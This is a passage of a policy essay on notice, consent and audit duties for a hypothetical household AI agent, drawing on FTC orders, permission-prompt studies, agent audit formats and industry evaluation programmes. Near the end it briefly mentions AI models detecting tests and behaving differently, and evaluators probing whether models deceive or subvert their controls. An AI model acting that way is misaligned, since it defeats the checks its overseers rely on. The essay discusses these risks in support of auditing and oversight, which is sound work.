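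A notice should therefore state limits as well as abilities. If it says Hob can spend up to $50 without asking, and Hob spends $80 without asking, the notice is false and the FTC would have a simple deception case, like the one over Amazon's deletion promise. Some companies might respond by not promising any limits, but they would then have to write "Hob can spend any amount without asking you", which would at least warn Dana.

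### Prompts that people click through

All of these duties assume that people read what they agree to, which critics of European privacy law doubt. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the rules on website cookies have trained people to click "accept" without learning anything.

People also tend to approve agents' permission prompts without reading them carefully. Of the 16 users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files. It links 80 to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that did not explain what an action would do.

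Yan's experiment gives better evidence because it compared designs. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories of action.

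| Who decided | Prompts per person | Extra actions blocked | Prompts about extra actions that users approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved two thirds of the extra actions they saw, and felt about as much in control as the other groups.

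All three groups saw the same descriptions of the actions, but the agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules and 12 of the 34 who approved everything individually. A click on "allow" is weak evidence of what someone wants if the design around the question changes the answer this much.

The experiment put nobody's money or messages at risk, and most people spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so it cannot show how tired they would be after a year. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the third group, so the comparison was not fully random. Some approvals were probably sincere, since nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight.

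These results are a good reason not to rely on prompts, but they do not justify hiding the camera. Hob's maker should ask rarely, leave sensitive functions off until Dana answers, and include protections that don't depend on her attention, such as the spending limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a wish for automatic approval, since repeated approval may only reflect fatigue.

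A provider can also reuse a specific consent within its original limits. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* did this and let 41.9% of tool calls proceed without a new prompt. If Dana has approved a weekly grocery order from one shop, Hob doesn't need to ask again next week, but it should ask before ordering from another shop.

Saved preferences could further reduce the number of questions. The European Commission has proposed one-click cookie consent that lasts six months, or preferences saved in the browser, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Governments dropped the cookie provisions from a compromise text in June 2026, iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reported. For household devices, a saved refusal would be more useful than a saved consent. Dana could choose "no cameras" once, and that choice would apply to every new device.

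### Guests and email recipients

Dana's friend Sam comes to dinner and mentions that he has lost his job. Hob mistakes a word for its name, records Sam and adds a note about him to its memory. Sam never saw the notice, and Dana could not consent on his behalf.

The American orders offer Sam little protection. The Vizio order leaves consent unclear even within a household. Judge Lasnik's ruling on the wife of an Alexa customer suggests that Amazon's terms would not bind a guest either, but that only preserves Sam's right to sue and does not require anyone to tell him about Hob. The European Union's Data Act defines the user as the person who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it or receives its services. It protects others mainly by leaving their existing privacy rights intact. For example, Dana could obtain Sam's personal data from the company only if there were a valid legal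 basis for giving it to her.

The German test, whether people can tell they are being recorded, is the best model. For Hob, that means a light or sound that a guest would notice, and a physical switch that lets Dana turn off the microphone and camera before the guest arrives. This is an inference, since the German ban might not apply to an ordinary-looking speaker.

An indicator light cannot warn people who write to Dana. If her sister emails her about a divorce, Dana's AI agent, Hob, will read the message without her sister knowing. Asking every sender for consent would make email unusable. People have also always risked a friend showing their letter to someone else or writing about it in a diary.

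But an AI provider, unlike a diary, can combine what thousands of friends have written about the same person. The better duty therefore limits what the provider may do with the information. Hob may use the email to answer Dana's question about when her sister is visiting, but the provider may not build a profile of the sister, sell what it learns about her, or keep a lasting note about the divorce unless Dana asks Hob to remember it. GM's promise to use driving data only for the stated purpose is the nearest precedent, though it protects GM's customers and not third parties like Dana's sister.

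When Hob sends a message of its own, the company can give the recipient some notice, such as a line at the bottom saying that an AI agent wrote the email and will read the reply. European law may already require the company to disclose that an AI agent wrote it where the agent deals directly with people. Knowing that the agent will read the reply is more useful to Dana's sister, who could then decide to phone instead.

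## Audit duties the cases support for AI agents

Dana reads in Hob's notice that the camera is off. If the camera is on, a clear notice makes the deception more convincing, so someone has to check the product against the notice. In several earlier cases, people with no official role did the checking. Independent researchers exposed the Sears software and the flaws in Lenovo's laptops, university researchers measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road, and a newspaper revealed GM's sales of driving data.

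Hob would be harder for outsiders to check because much of what it does happens on its maker's servers. An audit duty would let someone inspect what it does there.

### Three ways to check a company

The cases offer three models: outside assessments of Vizio's privacy programme, outside assessments of Lenovo's software security, and carmakers' duty to list their emission-control devices with the EPA.

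| Model | Who checks | What they see | How often | Who reads the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy assessment (Vizio) | An outside professional approved by the FTC | The company's privacy controls | Every two years | The FTC automatically gets the first report and can request the others |
| Software security assessment (Lenovo) | An outside professional | The security programme for preinstalled software | Every two years | The FTC, on the same terms |
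| Listing with a regulator (carmakers) | The EPA | A list of devices, and cars it can test | Before a new model goes on sale, and when it changes | The EPA |

The EPA's system suits hidden functions best because the agency can compare the manufacturer's list with the car. The system can still fail, as it did when Volkswagen left its software off the list and the standard laboratory test missed it. It also needs a law, a laboratory and engineers, which no agency has for AI agents. An assessment needs only a consent order and a hired firm, but its value depends on what the firm examines.

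### Assessments built on the company's own claims

Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, studied the published versions of the assessments of Google and Facebook. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), she called the assessments "woefully inadequate".

Google's assessor checked seven points chosen by Google's managers, including whether the company had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. In this method, called attestation, managers make a claim and the assessor looks for evidence to support it. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to athletes designing their own high-jump bar and having someone confirm that they cleared it.

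Hob's maker might claim to have "a process for reviewing new sensors". An assessor could confirm this by finding the form that staff fill in, without discovering that the camera was on.

Gray found no sign that the assessors had traced where personal data went or asked whether users had understood and agreed to its collection. Google's first assessment covered a period when, according to the FTC, the company had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The published version didn't mention this. The FTC had blacked out much of the text, so neither Gray nor the public could tell whether the assessors had done more.

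Other critics largely agreed with her. Hoofnagle, in *Assessing the FTC's privacy assessments*, warned that policymakers wrongly think assessments are as rigorous as formal audits. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that companies could in effect set the terms of their own evaluation. Facebook already had to undergo outside assessments when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, but it was press reports that prompted the FTC's new investigation, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019).

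### How the FTC tightened its orders

The FTC had already tried a stricter approach with Upromise, the toolbar company. In 2017 it alleged that Upromise had broken a 2012 order, partly by submitting assessments that were too narrow. Gray reports that under the new order the FTC approves each assessment's scope and design in advance. A specialist in website design must also certify that the company's notices are prominent and that users expressly consent.

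A similar specialist could ask 50 new Hob owners whether their Hob can spend money without asking them first. If 30 got the answer wrong, the notice would have failed, regardless of its type size.

In 2020 Andrew Smith, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, announced tougher terms for data security orders. According to *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), assessors must now identify the evidence for their conclusions, including their own sampling, employee interviews and document review. They must also give the FTC their supporting documents on request and cannot withhold them as confidential. The FTC can approve or reject an assessor every two years, as Paul Hastings' *The US Federal Trade Commission articulates a strengthened approach* explains.

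These terms address the complaint that assessors accepted what managers told them without checking it. They do less to widen the scope of assessments, because an assessor could sample hundreds of documents without ever switching on a Hob. The reform applied to new data security orders, so it did not change the 2017 orders against Vizio and Lenovo. The FTC's 2026 privacy order against GM requires no outside assessments.

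Gray also suggested that the FTC hire the assessors and make the companies pay for them. Assessors who want to be hired again have a reason to please whoever chose them, which under her proposal would be the FTC.

### Two weeks in a test kitchen

A better audit of Hob would start with a capability inventory, a structured list of what an agent can access, observe, remember and do. Hob's inventory would include the email account, the $50 spending limit, the microphone, the camera, the household notes and everyone who receives data.

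The assessor could then buy a Hob in a shop, use it in a kitchen for two weeks and compare the inventory with the device's network traffic and its log of tool calls. The traffic shows when the device sends data, how much and to which servers. The log shows each email it opened and each payment it made. If Hob contacted an unlisted server every night at three, its maker would have to explain why.

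The researchers who studied televisions could not read most of the traffic because it was encrypted. An assessor with legal authority could demand the keys and the server logs. The company might leave something out of the logs, but the assessor could roughly check them against the amount of traffic. If Hob sent 40 megabytes in a night and the logs account for only five, the logs are incomplete.

The assessor cannot find a dormant function by monitoring traffic, because a camera that is off sends nothing. The assessor would have to open the device to find the camera, and read the permissions on Dana's accounts to find out what Hob could do but hasn't yet.

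The FTC's orders against Vizio, Lenovo and GM do not expressly require this kind of comparison. The closest precedent is the emissions system, so requiring it for AI agents would probably take new legislation or an unusually detailed consent order.

### Tools from other suppliers

If Hob's maker buys the browser tool from another firm, the Lenovo order's rules on suppliers support a duty to review that tool.

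Hob's maker should ask what the tool reads, where it sends data and whose code it contains. The last question matters because the dangerous part of Lenovo's adware came from a supplier's supplier. An assessor could test the answers by opening a web page that contains an invented account number and checking whether the number turns up anywhere it shouldn't.

### Whether Hob forgets the walnuts

Amazon repeatedly failed to fix Alexa's deletion errors, which is a good reason to test deletion from the outside. The assessor could tell Hob that an invented uncle, Barnaby, is coming to dinner on Friday and is allergic to walnuts. She would then wait until Hob has written a note about him and the nightly backup has run before deleting the conversation and the note.

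After the promised deletion time, she searches the company's notes, summaries, logs and backups for "Barnaby" and "walnut". She also asks Hob to suggest a salad for Friday. If Hob suggests one "without walnuts, for your uncle", a copy of the information has survived.

One clean result would not prove that every deletion works, so she should repeat the test with different facts, including one that Hob has only inferred. The test is also weak for a model trained on Dana's conversations, because a fact may influence the model without appearing in an answer. For such a model, the assessor would have to check the training records to see whether the company removed deleted material before training.

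The Alexa order supports this check only in part, because it requires deletion but no outside test.

### A new check after an update

An assessment every two years would be of little use for Hob, because if its maker released an update every week, there would be about 100 new versions between reports. Carmakers must tell the EPA about changes to a model already in production, and a similar duty for agents could depend on the inventory. An update that improves Hob's recipes would need only automatic tests, while one that switches on the camera would need an outside check before release.

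AI models may detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did, so some checks should take place in real use, with the household's permission.

An FTC official quoted by Gray predicted that a privacy audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google can afford that, but a start-up with 2,000 customers may not be able to. A small company could reasonably begin with the inventory and the traffic test, and face a full audit only once it has more customers or its agent handles riskier tasks.

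### AgentRiskBOM

Software companies use a "bill of materials", a list of the components in a program. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. An ordinary bill of materials might show that Hob includes a browser library, but not that Hob can send emails without approval.

The format's ten groups of fields cover matters such as an agent's tools and their permissions, its memory and how long it keeps data, the actions that need a person's approval, and the logs available after an incident. A program can compare two versions of the record and flag differences.

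Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. Their program found and correctly classified all 33. This was an easy test, because each change was already in the record and the program only had to compare two structured files. The researchers never ran the agents to see whether the records were true.

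They also report that their format covers 14 of 16 relevant features, compared with one for an ordinary software list. But they chose the 16 features themselves and designed the format to add most of them.

Their most useful finding is about how well someone could reconstruct an incident from logs. On a 100-point scale, coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that answer questions from stored documents averaged 21. An assessor can compare Hob's inventory with its tool calls only if someone recorded the calls.

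The format has two gaps in covering hidden functions. None of its ten groups is specifically for sensors, though Hob's maker could enter the camera as a tool, and none is for what users have been told. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations, and it lets a company mark fields as unknown. It would be a good starting point for the assessor in the kitchen, but she would still be needed.

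### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on proof. It gives one released version of an agent between zero and seven "stripes", based on 40 capabilities such as protecting passwords or waiting for approval before a consequential action. It rates each capability from 0 to 3 and grades the supporting evidence separately.

The grade determines how much of the rating counts. Documentation earns 50% credit, code 70%, the developer's own test runs 85% and independent testing 100%. If Hob's manual describes an excellent approval step, Hob gets the top rating but only half the credit, or 0.50. A rival with an adequate step that an assessor can find in the code gets two thirds of 0.70, or about 0.47. A good description can therefore narrowly beat working code, which seems wrong, but an agent cannot earn more than two stripes unless test runs demonstrate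 its main safety behaviours.

This requirement suits hidden functions well. Naik and colleagues give the example of an approval step that exists in the code but that a setting has switched off in the live product, which only running the product would reveal.

This part of the method has not been tried yet. The study applied AgentStripes to 30 public collections of agent code, with AI models rating only the code and documentation. Seventeen agents earned one stripe, one earned two, and the other 12 got no definite level because the AI judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges looked at the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when they saw different evidence, only 11 of 22 did. The results therefore depend heavily on which files the judges see, which is worrying if the company being assessed chooses them. The thresholds were also set by judgment and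 have not yet been validated.

The "Users informed" capability in AgentStripes covers whether people know what the agent can do on their behalf. It counts only when it raises the score, so Hob's maker would lose no points by not telling users. "Personal data protected" works the same way. The researchers plan to count data protection normally in the next version, but "Users informed" would apparently remain a bonus.

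An audit result applies to one release and expires when the next one comes out. That rule is right for AI agents too, though following it would be expensive for a product that changes every week.

### Illinois's annual audits

Most agents in the AI Agent Index had no public record of outside testing, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require some large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Similar laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

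The Act avoids some of the weaknesses Gray found in FTC assessments. Auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. They must not have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee must not depend on the result. They must describe their methods and any material failure to comply. But the developer still chooses the auditor and, within limits, decides what to redact before it publishes the report and sends a copy to the state.

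The audit would probably miss Hob's camera. The Act is about catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on managing and reporting such risks. Developers must also publish some basic facts about each model, including the kinds of output it supports but not the kinds of input, such as sound or video. If Hob's maker rents its model from another company, the Act does not apply to the maker.

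### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but the commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

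Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells these assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the history of FTC assessments suggests the question is fair.

The accord's closest provision to a rule on hidden functions is that companies should ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That would cover Hob breaking into the pizzeria's computer, but not Hob reading ten years of Dana's email on its first night, because Hob's maker intended that. Most of the hidden functions in the device cases were also intentional.

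### Assessors inside AI companies

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect model behaviour such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

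OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. He notes that Altman was responding to Anthropic's pledge to give embedded outside evaluators the same level of access.

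The assessors at OpenAI can see far more than the researchers who tested televisions from outside, but they look for a different problem, which is whether a model deceives people or escapes its developer's control. If Hob sent Dana's notes to an advertiser she had never heard of because its maker had instructed it to, the model would be fully under its maker's control, and the maker would be the one deceiving her.

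Under its agreement, Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The same right would be useful in a privacy audit. An assessor could tell Dana that the audit included a test of the microphone but that the company had not allowed access to the server logs.
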